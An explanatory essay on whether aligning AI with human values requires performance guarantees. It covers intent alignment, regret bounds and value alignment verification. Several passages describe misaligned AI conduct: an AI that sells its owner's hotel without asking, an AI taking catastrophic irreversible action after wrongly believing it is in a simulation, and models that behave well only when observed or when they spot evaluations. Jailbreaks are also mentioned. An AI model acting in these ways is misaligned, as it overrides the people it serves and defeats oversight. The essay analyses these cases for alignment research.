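# Value alignment and performance guarantees: whether aligning AI with human values requires a guarantee

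## What alignment is and what a guarantee is

Value alignment means, loosely, that an artificial intelligence (AI) system serves the human values or intentions that people want it to serve. Researchers have tried to make this precise in several conflicting ways, and they disagree about whether calling a system aligned commits the speaker to a claim about how it will behave. An engineer who calls a bridge safe for lorries is committed to a claim about what will happen when a lorry drives onto it. Someone who calls an AI system aligned with human values might be making the same kind of commitment, or might only be describing what the system is trying to do.

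Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, raised the worry about alignment before the term was in use. His 1960 paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* discussed draughts-playing programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. It also described how machines might go wrong. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsalable stock before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points while sacrificing the country's survival, if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to step in should first be "quite sure"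 that they have given it the purpose they want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

The condition in that sentence matters, and it tends to get shortened in quotation. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) keeps the part about being unable to interfere but cuts Wiener's reason for it, which is that nobody has the data to intervene before the action is complete. With that reason included, operators need to be quite sure only if they cannot see in time what the machine is doing or cannot stop it. Wiener added that an off switch alone is not enough. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work perfectly well but who falls over because he gets no signal from them about his position.

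Gabriel and Ghazavi divide the modern problem into two tasks. People have to "ensure" that the values of AI systems match human ones, and to "guarantee" that they can still control the technology. The slightly stronger word, "guarantee", applies to control. They also cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote in 2019 that value alignment fails when people give machines objectives "imperfectly aligned with our own". Taken literally, this makes any mismatch a failure, though few employees have objectives that perfectly match their employer's.

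A common definition of alignment covers an AI system's goals, values and behaviour, but scientists cannot yet say what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. Much current research therefore uses a narrower definition, in which alignment means ensuring that an AI system behaves as intended. This definition is usable, but it doesn't specify whose intentions count, in which situations the system must follow them, or how reliably. On the first question, Gabriel and Ghazavi note that most technical discussion involves one person and one machine, whereas a widely used system has to deal with many people who want different things.

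### Alignment, assurance and robustness

Assurance is the work of finding out, and showing others, whether a system performs as expected. It starts with a specification, a precise and checkable statement of which behaviour or outcomes are acceptable. People then check that the specification captures what is needed (validation), build the system, and check that it meets the specification (verification). Alignment is a property of the system, while assurance is something people do and can do badly. A system might be aligned even if nobody has checked, and people might do thorough assurance and find that the system is not aligned.

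Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, distinguish "hard" assurances from "soft" ones. A hard assurance is structured evidence that a system meets its design specification, of the kind a certifying authority would want. A performance guarantee is a hard assurance. A soft assurance is anything about the system that raises or lowers a user's trust in it. In their running example, a driverless vehicle leads a convoy past a hostile pursuer while a human supervises from a distance. If the vehicle reports its probability of escape, that report is a soft assurance, because it affects how far the supervisor relies on the plan. Israelsen and Ahmed want designers to use such signals to help people rely on a system appropriately, but their definition doesn't require the signals to be true.

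A system is robust if it keeps behaving as intended under a broad range of circumstances, including unfamiliar inputs and inputs that an adversary has designed to make it fail. Chatbots fall short of this when users find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get them to produce text the developer meant them to refuse. If alignment means only behaving as intended, robustness seems to be alignment over a wider range of situations. But if alignment also depends on a system's aims, a system can be robust without being aligned. A bottle factory that keeps up its output through power cuts and sabotage is robust in the ordinary engineering sense, even if that output is bankrupting its owner, and its robustness then makes the bankruptcy more likely.

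### The five components of a guarantee

A performance guarantee is a justified statement that a system's behaviour will meet a stated standard under stated conditions and assumptions. ISO/IEC/IEEE's vocabulary standard, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. It defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that limits both the values of a clearly defined property and the uncertainty about those values, for a given duration and under stated conditions. An assurance argument connects the claim to evidence and assumptions.

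This can be slightly rearranged into five components. Suppose a sign beside a small road bridge reads "18 tonnes". The figures in the table are invented, but a real rating would need an entry in every row.

| Component | What it settles | The bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Property | What the guarantee promises | The bridge carries the vehicle without collapsing or bending permanently |
| Scope | The inputs, situations and period it covers | One vehicle at a time, up to 18 tonnes, until the next inspection in six years |
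| Permitted failure rate | How often the promise may fail | At most one chance in 100,000 each year |
| Assumptions | What must be true for the argument to work | The steel is as strong as the supplier certified; the river has not undermined the piers |
| Evidence | Why anyone should believe it | Stress calculations, a trial with a loaded lorry, an inspector's report |

The driver sees one number, and the rest sits in a file at the council offices.

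Scope and assumptions are easy to confuse. If a 30-tonne lorry brings the bridge down, the guarantee has not failed, because it never covered lorries that heavy. If a 15-tonne lorry falls through the deck because the river has eroded a pier, the lorry was within scope and the guarantee failed because an assumption was false. The driver could have read the weight limit on the sign but could hardly have inspected the foundations. ISO/IEC/IEEE makes the corresponding distinction between a valid argument, whose conclusion follows from its premises, and a sound one, whose premises are also true. A correct calculation based on the wrong steel strength is valid but not sound, so the bridge can still collapse.

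A guarantee can sound broader when a limit on its scope is stated as an assumption instead. For example, "safe for all users, assuming that no user is malicious" is equivalent to "safe for users who are not malicious". Anyone comparing guarantees should therefore read their scope and assumptions together.

The permitted failure rate describes how often the bridge fails if the engineer's argument is right. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that her calculation contains a serious mistake, and that a bridge with such a mistake has a one in ten chance of collapsing in a given year. That possibility adds one chance in 10,000, which brings the total to about eleven times the permitted rate of one in 100,000. When the calculated failure rate is very small, the risk that comes from a mistake in the argument can easily exceed it.

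The bridge analogy is weakest on the property being guaranteed. Everyone knows roughly what it means for a bridge to hold, and the rating doesn't cover whether the road leads anywhere worthwhile. For human values, there is no agreed specification to put in the first row. Scope is also difficult. Gabriel and Ghazavi observe that asking whether an AI system is compassionate means asking about a standing disposition, that is, what it would do across a variety of circumstances. If alignment is like compassion in this respect, a claim of alignment always has a scope, even if the person making it hasn't stated it.

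### Regret and the kinds of guarantee

To promise something about performance by human values, one needs a way to measure the shortfall. The usual measure is regret. Call the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation its policy, written π. Let V(π) be how good the results of following π are, by the human's values, and let π* be the best policy available. Then

Regret(π) = V(π*) − V(π)

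In the bottle factory example, again with invented figures, if stopping production in time would have left the owner £1 million better off and the machine's policy leaves him £2 million worse off, the regret is £3 million. If V counted only bottles, the same policy might have no regret, which was more or less Wiener's complaint. The formula's usefulness therefore depends on how well V represents what people value, and nobody has written down V for human values in general. Where many people are affected, someone must also decide whose values V represents.

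Regret has other limits. It compares a policy with the best one available, so a system with zero regret can still do badly if every option was bad. It also doesn't distinguish bad aims from incompetence, since a well-meaning but incompetent system can have as much regret as a hostile one. This distinction matters for Paul Christiano's definition of alignment, which depends on what a system is trying to do, and matters less for the formal definitions based on what it achieves.

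A bound on regret, or on any other measure of failure, can vary in strength. Here, ε is the largest acceptable regret and δ is a small probability.

- A worst-case guarantee holds for every case within its scope: regret is at most ε in all of them.
- A high-probability guarantee may fail, but with a probability no higher than a stated number: the chance that regret exceeds ε is at most δ.
- An expected-value guarantee limits the average: regret may be large in some cases so long as its mean is at most ε.
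- An asymptotic guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data, time or training: regret shrinks towards zero as the system learns, with no promise about how far it has got by any particular date.

These guarantees can rank the same systems differently. Suppose two systems each handle 1,000 equally likely tasks. The first loses 1 point of value on every task. The second loses nothing on 999 tasks and 1,000 points on the remaining one. Both have an expected regret of 1 point per task. Only the second satisfies a high-probability guarantee of zero regret with δ set at one in 1,000. The first does better under a worst-case guarantee, because its regret never exceeds 1. Which system is preferable depends on what the 1,000 points represent. In Israelsen and Ahmed's convoy example, the ideal policy maximises the vehicle's utility on average, but the pursuer could still catch the convoy on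 a particular occasion.

High-probability guarantees also allow more failures as use grows. A system that fails on one request in a million will fail about ten times in ten million requests. The probability also depends on how the requests are chosen. If δ describes requests drawn at random from ordinary users, we can infer little from it about a user who is searching for a request that fails.

Asymptotic guarantees have the opposite problem, because they may hold despite any finite run of early disasters. This is harmless for a draughts program, which can lose many games while it learns, but dangerous for Wiener's other example, a machine that learns to fight a push-button war. Wiener remarked that enough real experience to train the machine properly would probably leave "humanity already wiped out".

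Even a worst-case guarantee depends on its scope and assumptions, so the list is not a ranking from strong to weak. A worst-case guarantee that covers a dozen laboratory inputs may be less useful than a 99% guarantee over everything users do.

### Three claims about alignment and guarantees

When people say that alignment requires a guarantee, they might mean any of the following.

- The meaning claim: a guarantee is part of what "aligned" means, so a system without one is not aligned, however well it behaves.
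- The knowledge claim: nobody can know that a system is aligned without a guarantee.
- The deployment claim: nobody may responsibly put a system into use without a guarantee that it is aligned.

People often use arguments for one of these claims to support another, but the three are logically independent.

A rated bridge is, by definition, one that an engineer has assessed. A bridge can be strong without an assessment, as Roman arches were long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them. According to the meaning claim, "aligned" is a word like "rated". Someone who thinks it is more like "strong" can still accept the knowledge claim, because nobody can tell by looking whether a new bridge will hold.

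If "aligned" applies by definition only to systems with a guarantee, then the knowledge claim is trivially true, since nobody can know that a system is aligned unless it has a guarantee. The substantive question is whether anyone can know, without a guarantee, that a system will do what people want. The meaning claim does not settle this, just as the definition of "rated" does not settle whether a farmer can know that his unrated bridge is sound.

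The farmer's case also shows that the knowledge claim can be false while the deployment claim is true. After thirty years of driving a tractor over the same planks, he may well know that they will hold, without a calculation or a stated failure rate. The council could still reasonably refuse to open the bridge to the public, because strangers have no way to check what he knows. The reverse is true of a rope bridge over a shallow stream. Walkers may not know whether it will hold, and may be unable to find out without an engineer, but nobody calls them irresponsible for trying it when the worst outcome is wet feet.

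Wiener warned that people should be sure of a machine's purpose before starting it if they could not stop it in time. His warning does not address what words mean. He did not say whether being sure requires a guarantee or whether weaker evidence would be enough.

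## Definitions of alignment by what the system is trying to do

Under some definitions, whether a system is aligned depends on what it is trying to do, whatever the results. The best known is in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), where the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Researchers now call this property intent alignment, to distinguish it from broader uses of "alignment".

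Christiano compares A to a human assistant who is trying their hardest. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or notice the side effect without realising that H would mind it. They may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. These mistakes don't make the assistant less aligned, because Christiano uses the word to describe motives, not knowledge or ability. Learning more about H would make the assistant better, but not more aligned.

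In Christiano's example, A thinks that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. On the de re reading, "what H wants" refers to oranges, which A is not trying to get. On the de dicto reading, A is trying to do what H wants, whatever that is, and buying apples is a mistaken way of doing it. Christiano intends the de dicto reading, so he counts A as aligned.

He applies the same test to asking questions. Whether A should check with H before buying depends on how much H cares, how sure A is, and how much the interruption would annoy H. A can also misjudge whether to ask and still be aligned.

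### Why no performance guarantee follows

Christiano's definition of alignment requires only that an AI (A) try to do what a person (H) wants. To get H oranges, A must also know which fruit H prefers and which shops are open, and be able to get there and back. The definition doesn't limit how often A can fail through lack of knowledge or ability, or how much damage those failures can cause.

The definition has some behavioural content. If H complained about the apples every week and A kept buying them, people would start to doubt that A was trying. If A is trying, it would at least buy oranges once it believed H preferred them. But this connects A's actions only to its beliefs, which may have no connection to the facts.

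A system can also try to do what H wants without sharing H's values. A contractor may do excellent work for a client purely for the fee, and an AI system might serve H well because cooperating happens to suit its own ends. Christiano's definition doesn't distinguish such a system from one that shares H's values, since both are trying to do what H wants. But the system that cooperates for its own ends may stop when cooperating no longer serves them.

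Christiano therefore rejects the meaning claim, that "aligned" includes a guarantee by definition, but his definition is compatible with the knowledge claim and the deployment claim. Someone could accept his definition and still refuse to deploy an intent-aligned system until an engineer had bounded the damage it might do.

Other definitions that seem close to Christiano's include a word about performance. He noted in the comments that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment research group, had called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", and he considered this basically the same as his own definition. The two differ slightly, because "reliably" needs a scope and a failure rate. Christiano's own usage also varies. *AI alignment topics*, his undated note about research funding, defines alignment as building systems that "robustly advance human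 interests". A well-intentioned shopper that always brings the wrong fruit would not meet that definition.

Christiano admits that the 2018 definition is "extremely imprecise". It is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system. He thinks it is a mistake to equate a system's motive with whatever its training optimised it for, because evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness and few people are trying to maximise that. He considers "what H wants" even more problematic. Guaranteeing intent alignment, let alone good results, would require a way to check both the system's motive and what H wants.

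### Two ways of dividing the problem

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defended the definition in a long comment on the post. He read it as a way to divide the work of building AI that does what people want. Christiano's approach is to build a system that is trying to help, and then make it competent enough to succeed. The rival approach is to define the behaviour people want, and then find a way to optimise for it.

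Shah had several reasons for preferring to divide the problem into motivation and competence. He could easily imagine a person who was trying to help him, but not one who knew how to derive the optimal behaviour for his goals, let alone carry it out. He also thought that errors would do less damage under this approach. If a powerful optimiser has a slightly wrong definition of good behaviour, it may push hard towards the very outcomes where that definition differs from the real aim. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops tracking a goal once people optimise for the measure. He argued that a well-motivated but incompetent system would probably cause small problems, so the "safety guarantees" of his preferred approach "degrade more slowly and smoothly". These are hardly guarantees, since he stated no scope or failure rate for them. Shah himself listed informality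 as a drawback of the approach.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about alignment, had two objections, one of which was about priorities. A well-meaning AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral judgement couldn't keep up, or persuade them of bad moral arguments that it sincerely believed. He argued that a narrow definition classes such problems as failures of competence, which makes them look less important. Christiano partly agreed, saying he shouldn't have called the excluded problems less urgent in the post, because it is bad to set research priorities by choosing a definition.

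Wei Dai also objected that motivation and competence don't separate cleanly. In one example, an AI perfectly imitates a well-meaning human and can question a superintelligent oracle. The imitation carelessly asks a question that causes the oracle to optimise for something harmful, and the world ends. Shah first called this a failure of competence, since the imitation never wanted the world to end. When Wei Dai asked about the imitation and the oracle together, Shah said that the combined system fails on motivation, mostly because it has no single motive. Christiano answered that the combined system is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such a question.

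Wei Dai saw that if a system can be aligned in some situations but not others, the claim "this AI is aligned" is incomplete unless it specifies the situations. Christiano's definition of intent alignment doesn't mention this scope, but his answer about the oracle depends on it.

### Kosoy's objection

Shah's case relies on incompetence being fairly harmless. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical, learning-theoretic approach to alignment, disputed this in a review of Christiano's post. She argued that an AI system can be far better than any human at some things and worse at others, so a well-meaning system might be superb at carrying out plans but poor at understanding the user. Its mistakes could then be "sophisticated plans that are catastrophic for the user".

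In Kosoy's own example, an AI called Alpha comes to believe that it is living in a simulation controlled by a hostile agent, Beta. It acts on this belief and does something irreversible that suits Beta and ruins the real user. Shah replied that if Alpha could predict that the user would say no, it would at least not be corrigible (willing to accept human correction), and it would be hard to call it intent-aligned. Kosoy answered that Alpha might be unable to predict this, because in the simulated world the user would have said yes. Shah accepted that such cases were possible in theory but doubted that they were likely. He thought an AI was more likely to pursue something people don't want.

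Kosoy also gave a more everyday example. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches what people do and infers a reward function, a numerical scoring of what they value. Suppose the system makes bad assumptions about human behaviour and infers an entirely wrong reward function. It is unclear whether the system is trying to do what the user wants but is mistaken about what that is, or is trying to do something else. Shah said that, as she described it, the system was not intent-aligned, though he granted that the case was fuzzy. This fits awkwardly with the apples example, where the shopper also has a false belief about H's preferences but Christiano counts the shopper as aligned. The most likely difference is that the shopper would change course if H objected, whereas a system that has settled on a reward function might not. If so, the definition depends heavily on what the system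 would do in circumstances that haven't arisen.

She also argued that intent alignment is too easy to satisfy. Suppose a system's model of the world contains a symbol for "true reward", defined as whatever the user truly wants. If the system maximises its expected true reward, it counts as intent-aligned. But unless its designers build in specific assumptions about what true reward is like, such a system "can be anything at all". It could do something monstrous, and under the definition this would count as an innocent mistake.

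### Alignment as a bound on regret

Kosoy instead defines alignment by a bound on regret, the gap between what a system achieves and what the best policy would have achieved. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* calls her method "desiderata-first", meaning that she writes down precise criteria that would make any algorithm safe, then looks for algorithms that provably meet them. In her exchange with Shah, she described three steps: formulating a learning protocol, formalising a set of assumptions about reality, and proving that the protocol has a reasonable subjective regret bound under those assumptions.

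Let μ stand for one way that the world and the user might be, and R_μ(π) for the regret of a policy π if μ is true. Objective regret is this figure for the world as it really is. Subjective regret is the average of R_μ(π) over all the possible worlds, weighted by a prior ζ, which gives each world a probability:

R_ζ(π) = Σ ζ(μ) R_μ(π)

Suppose a policy has no regret in ordinary worlds and a regret of 10,000 in one strange world, which has a prior probability of one in 10,000. Its subjective regret is 1, but its objective regret is 10,000 if the strange world is the real one. In the last section's terms, a subjective regret bound is an expected-value guarantee that averages over somebody's beliefs.

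The main reason for using the subjective version is traps, which are actions that cause irreparable damage. A system can't safely learn which actions are traps by trying them, so without some prior knowledge it can't guarantee low regret in every conceivable world. Kosoy proposes a prior that guarantees some actions to be safe in the short term, such as doing nothing or asking the user questions from a restricted range. This prior excludes any hypothesis that would push Alpha into acting without consulting the user, which removes the opportunity Beta had.

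Shah replied that the result now depends entirely on the prior, and that Kosoy had made the same complaint about intent alignment. He was right that both approaches need assumptions. A regret bound at least requires the researcher to write them down, so critics can challenge them. Shah considered this a drawback as well, because a theorem can only use assumptions that someone can express mathematically, such as a limit on how sharply a function may change. Informal reasoning can use an assumption like "a human thinking for a day is safe", which is vaguer but more likely to be true. Kosoy thought that mathematicians could formalise that assumption too.

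The prior could be anyone's, and Kosoy's research includes a "dynamically subjective" version that judges the system by the user's beliefs as they change over time. This works only if the AI can model those beliefs accurately, a condition known as realizability. If the beliefs are too complex for the AI to model, the bound guarantees nothing, even though the AI may already be powerful enough to do catastrophic damage.

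A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* claims that any reasonable algorithm for learning from rewards, including deep learning versions, must have subjective regret that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior, although nobody can yet describe the right prior or the rate of convergence. An operator could do very little with this guarantee, because it is asymptotic and she wouldn't know which prior it refers to or how long she would have to wait.

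### How much theory safety needs

Shah and Kosoy disagreed more fundamentally about whether proofs are the right source of confidence at all. Shah asked Kosoy to imagine a bridge designer who assumes that the force on a bridge will never exceed some value, proves that it will stand, and sees it collapse because of resonance, which he hadn't thought of. Kosoy replied that resonance follows from the equations of motion, so a proof that covered every force below the limit would cover resonance too, whether or not the designer had heard of it. Shah answered that the designer would have set the limit with wind and cars in mind, and set it too low. Kosoy was right that a valid proof covers dangers nobody has listed, but only if its assumptions hold, and Shah doubted that people can find realistic assumptions about anything as complicated as the world an AI acts in.

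Shah denies the knowledge claim, saying that confidence in safety often comes from tests. Kosoy thought that it comes from tests and theory together, and that theory's share should rise with the stakes and novelty of the project. For example, nobody can rely on trial and error to send a spaceship to Mars. Kosoy's view is close to a deployment claim restricted to dangerous and unfamiliar systems.

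Shah used a puzzle to defend working on the easier target. Someone will flip a fair coin 21 times, and you have to say whether heads or tails came up more often. Machine A is easy to build but has a 1% chance of misreporting each flip. Machine B is perfect, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time. Shah said that A is much the better plan, and he is right about the puzzle. A's occasional errors only matter when the count is close, so it gets the majority right about 97% of the time, while trying for B and guessing if it isn't ready succeeds 75% of the time. He warned that the puzzle doesn't model alignment properly, and its independent 1% errors leave out Kosoy's concern, which is that there will be one large error exactly where the system is most capable.

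### A well-meaning system that sells a hotel

Suppose a hotel owner asks an AI system to stop the hotel from losing money and gives it authority to sign contracts. The system is a superhuman planner but has a poor understanding of what she wants. It reads ten years of her emails about the heating bills and concludes that she would be glad to get rid of the building. Over a weekend, it gets three developers to bid against each other, sells the hotel for 40% above its valuation, and rehouses the long-term guests on generous terms. But she was only grumbling about the heating, and had intended to live in the hotel for the rest of her life.

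By Christiano's definition the system was aligned, because it was trying to do what she wanted. The case is like the apples example, but with a larger purchase. The system should probably have asked her, but under his definition an aligned system can misjudge when to ask.

Shah's replies to Kosoy suggest that he would first ask whether the system could have predicted her answer. A planner that can run an auction among developers can presumably predict that people want to be told before their home is sold. If it predicted that she would refuse and went ahead, he would say that it wasn't corrigible and probably wasn't intent-aligned either. If it had no idea that she would refuse, he would call the sale an unusual failure of competence.

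Kosoy could judge the outcome without deciding what the system was trying to do. If modest savings would have been worth 50 to the owner and the sale was worth minus 200, the objective regret is 250, and the system fails any sensible regret bound.

Suppose the system's own prior gave only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the owner loved the hotel, and that selling it was otherwise the best policy. The subjective regret of selling was then 0.25, so the sale satisfies the bound. The sale fails badly if regret is measured against the owner's beliefs, but that version of the bound holds only if the system can model her, and in this example it can't. A regret bound would have protected her only with something like Kosoy's further restriction, a prior under which the system asks before doing anything it can't undo, and that safeguard could be required without any theory of regret.

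Kosoy is right about harm, since the example shows that good motives combined with great ability can be disastrous. But "aligned" may still be the right word for the system's motives, and Christiano could accept every figure above.

### Whether a motive implies reliability

In the same exchange, Shah agreed that intent alignment can't depend only on the action a system takes in one state, and said it might depend on what the system would do in other states. A motive then looks like a disposition, which is how Gabriel and Ghazavi saw compassion. If dispositions are reliable by nature, a definition based on motives may include a guarantee about behaviour after all.

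*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) draws on Aristotle to give the fullest account of alignment as a disposition. Aristotle distinguished a virtuous person from a continent one, who does the right thing while struggling against a desire to do otherwise. The two may act identically on an ordinary day. Zare separates output-level alignment, in which a system's behaviour satisfies evaluators across a set of tasks, from dispositional alignment, in which its internal workings stay appropriately sensitive to values when contexts, incentives and disturbances change.

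Reliability is part of this definition. For Zare a disposition is virtuous to the extent that the system reliably moves towards appropriate internal states across a relevant range of contexts. That supplies a scope, though no failure rate. But it is the internal states that are reliable, and Zare's formal sketch shows why results may not be. An action a depends on the system's internal state x and on its estimate ĉ of the circumstances:

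a = π(x, ĉ)

The definition does not include the real circumstances, c. Two systems with identical dispositions will act differently if one has misread the situation. The hotel system might have had an admirable disposition and a terrible estimate of its circumstances, ĉ. Zare, following Aristotle, counts skill at reading situations as part of practical wisdom, which makes character a more demanding standard than Christiano's. A system with full practical wisdom would not have sold the hotel, but a definition that requires such wisdom includes some of the competence that Christiano left out.

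*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) also includes reliability in its definition. It calls alignment robust if a system keeps the same underlying normative commitments when it gains new capabilities, encounters contexts absent from its training, or acquires tools and resources. The definition again covers the system's commitments but not how well the system acts on them.

Spizzirri argues that current training methods can't produce robust alignment, because they optimise a system towards a fixed representation of human values. The argument combines three problems: records of what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose, human values conflict in ways that no common scale resolves, and a capable system changes the conditions under which its designers specified those values. For example, designers might train an assistant to get users' consent before it takes consequential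 actions. After years of friendly help, users may trust it enough to approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still gets explicit approval, but that approval protects their autonomy less well than it did. Spizzirri blames "closure", the point at which the specification stops responding to the process it governs, and recommends systems that keep revising their value concepts through contact with human moral life.

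The consent example shows well how a commitment can stay fixed while its effects go bad. The general argument is less secure. Spizzirri says that a system optimised against a fixed target becomes sensitive to the target and not to the values behind it. Christiano warned against this inference with his point about reproductive fitness. A fixed target may produce a system that pursues only the target, but it may also produce something else, better or worse. The proposal also contains a tension, because robust alignment means keeping the same commitments, while an open system must be free to revise the concepts in which it holds them. Someone has to tell a legitimate revision from a slow corruption, and Spizzirri acknowledges that checking an open system is at least as hard as checking a closed one.

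### What would count as evidence of a disposition

Good behaviour during evaluation is weak evidence of what a model is trying to do, because many dispositions would produce it. A model may refuse a dangerous request because it represents the harm, because the request resembles a test, or because refusing has earned reward before. Researchers have also trained or observed models that behave well only when there are signs that they are being observed. Zare also cites a finding that the values language models express become less stable as conversations lengthen, which suggests that a chatbot's persona is not yet much like a stable character.

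Zare proposes a test in which researchers push a model's internal activity away from its normal pattern, keep pushing for a while, and then stop. If the model has a stable disposition, it should return to an appropriate state by itself, even in contexts that don't repeat the original instructions or hints of reward. The most important part of the test is the control, a second system that behaves just as well during evaluation but for a different reason, such as a prompt or training that rewarded it for spotting evaluations. If both systems recover in the same way, the test has failed to distinguish a disposition from a performance. Even a clear difference would not show that the disposition was good, since a vicious one can recover just as firmly. Zare calls character "a source of robustness, not a guarantee of goodness".

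Spizzirri lists signs that would support a claim of open, robust alignment:

- The system keeps coherent commitments when contexts change.
- It resolves conflicts between values case by case, without a frozen ranking.
- It revises its value concepts when new moral categories appear.
- It resists manipulation and any drift towards merely useful goals.

Researchers might look for these inside a model, for example by checking whether its circuits track morally relevant features or only things that correlate with reward. Spizzirri says that current methods can't measure this in the most advanced models, and admits that the paper gives no criteria for telling genuine responsiveness to moral reasons from a sophisticated simulation. Methods for producing the right motives are no further along. *Giving AIs safe motivations* sets out a four-step approach but states that it does not warrant high confidence,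 because it needs significant scientific progress first.

Suppose Zare's test worked anyway, and a model recovered in 196 of 200 well-chosen contexts while the control recovered in 90. That would be real evidence of a disposition. The result would also include a property, a scope and an observed failure rate, so adding a statement of its assumptions would bring it close to a guarantee. But the guarantee would cover the model's return to an appropriate internal state, and the hotel owner would still need to know how well the model understood her.

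## Definitions of alignment by what the system achieves

The hotel owner lost her home even though the system was trying to help her. Other definitions ignore what a system is trying to do and compare what it achieves with what the human wanted, as Kosoy's regret bound does. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) gave a simpler definition in *Value Alignment Verification* because they wanted a "driver's test" that a person could give any robot to check whether its behaviour fits her values.

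They represent a human's values as a reward function, R, which scores every state of the world. A robot is exactly value aligned if its policy is optimal under that function. The approximate version allows a tolerance, ε. Let V\*(s) be the value, by the human's reward function, of acting as well as possible from state s onwards, and let V_π(s) be the value of following the robot's policy π from the same state. The policy is ε-value aligned in an environment if

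V\*(s) − V_π(s) ≤ ε for every state s

The left side is regret, measured from s. Exact alignment is the case where ε is zero.

Motives aren't part of this definition, but it still rules out some systems with bad ones. A robot that behaves well only so that it can rob its owner later is not aligned, because the inequality has to hold in every state, including the one where she has given it the keys.

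The definition supplies much of what a guarantee needs, because it limits regret in every state of one environment. But V is an expected value, so even an exactly aligned robot can perform disastrously on a given day through bad luck. The definition also doesn't require evidence. A robot can satisfy it when nobody has checked, so the meaning claim is strictly false here. Still, anyone who calls a robot aligned in this sense makes a definite claim about its performance, which Christiano's definition doesn't require.

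The Asilomar AI Principles, a widely endorsed set of guidelines, use a stronger wording, under which designers should build highly autonomous systems whose goals and behaviours "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". Brown and colleagues quote this as a definition of value alignment, which would make assurance part of what the term means. It reads more naturally as a requirement that designers assure that the system aligns, which makes sense only if "align" already has a meaning.

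### An afternoon at the seaside

Suppose a robot plans an afternoon for a woman who likes museums twice as much as the beach. Option A is three hours on the beach. Option B is an hour on the beach, an hour and a half in a museum, and the rest of the time on a bus. The features are hours on the beach and hours in a museum, so A is (3, 0) and B is (1, 1.5). Her weights are (1, 2). An option's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight.

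| Option | Features | Her score, weights (1, 2) | Robot with weights (1, 1.5) | Robot with weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | (1, 1.5) | 4 | 3.25 | 2.5 |

The robot with weights (1, 1.5) undervalues museums but still picks B, so it is exactly aligned. The robot with weights (1, 1) picks A, which is worth 3 to her, while B is worth 4, so it is aligned only to a tolerance of 1.

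These verdicts depend on the options available. Suppose the bus company adds a later bus home from the beach, which creates an option C with three and a half hours of beach and no museum. She scores C at 3.5 and still prefers B. The robot with weights (1, 1.5) also scores C at 3.5, but it scores B at only 3.25, so it now chooses C, which she scores 0.5 lower than B. The robot is no longer exactly aligned, even though its weights haven't changed.

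### Setting the driver's test

A tester can't simply check whether the robot's reward function equals hers, because infinitely many reward functions lead to the same best policy. Brown and colleagues start with the easiest case, in which she can write down her reward function and the robot can answer questions about its values. They assume that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features, and that the robot is rational, meaning it always picks an action that maximises its reward.

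1. The tester works out the best policy under her own reward function.
2. In each state, she pairs every best action with every worse one, and subtracts the features she would expect after the worse action from those she would expect after the best one.
3. Each difference gives her a condition: when she applies the robot's weights to it, the result must be positive.
4. She deletes any condition that the others already imply.
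5. She asks the robot enough questions to check the conditions that remain.

At the seaside, with only A and B on offer, there is one pair to compare. B minus A is (−2, 1.5), so the condition on the robot's weights, w₁ and w₂, is

−2w₁ + 1.5w₂ > 0

Weights of (1, 1.5) give 0.25 and pass, while weights of (1, 1) give −0.5 and fail. The tester can find out whether the robot passes by asking which afternoon it prefers.

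The weights that meet every condition form a flat-sided region that Brown and colleagues call the aligned reward polytope. The result must be strictly positive to rule out ties. For example, a robot with weights (3, 4) scores A and B at 9 each and might choose either. In the extreme case, a robot whose reward is always zero is perfectly rational whatever it does, so the tester learns nothing from knowing that it is rational.

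The number of questions needed in step 5 depends on what the robot can answer. If it can report its weights, one question is enough. If it can only report its reward in states that she picks, she needs at most k questions, where k is the number of features. If it can only report the total reward it expects from a given state or action, she needs at most k(d + 1) questions, where d is the largest number of states that one action might lead to. If it can only compare two courses of action, the number of randomly chosen comparisons she needs grows logarithmically with the precision she wants.

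In one example, a robot crosses a gridded island to reach a green square worth 50 points. It loses 1 point for each white square it crosses and 50 for each blue water square. Two comparisons are enough to verify whether any rational robot is aligned with these values. The first checks that it prefers reaching the green square to wandering over more white squares, and the second checks that it prefers crossing white squares to crossing blue ones.

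The rationality assumption allows two answers to replace observing the robot all over the island. If the robot always maximises a single reward function, an answer about one choice limits what that function can be, and therefore the robot's other choices. Without that assumption, the robot's answer about the water can't be used to predict what it will do when it gets there.

Brown and colleagues also prove that two test environments are enough to determine ε-value alignment across infinitely many environments, if the tester can build any test environment and read the robot's entire policy in each. The environments covered may differ in their actions and in how those actions work, but they must share the same states and human reward function. Two tests can still require a lot of information, since a policy for a world with a million states contains a million answers. The proof also uses a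 demanding condition to ensure ε-value alignment in every such environment, requiring the human's and robot's reward functions to differ by no more than ε(1 − γ)/2 in any state, where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 and a tolerance ε of 10, the reward functions must agree to within 0.05 in every state.

### When the values are implicit

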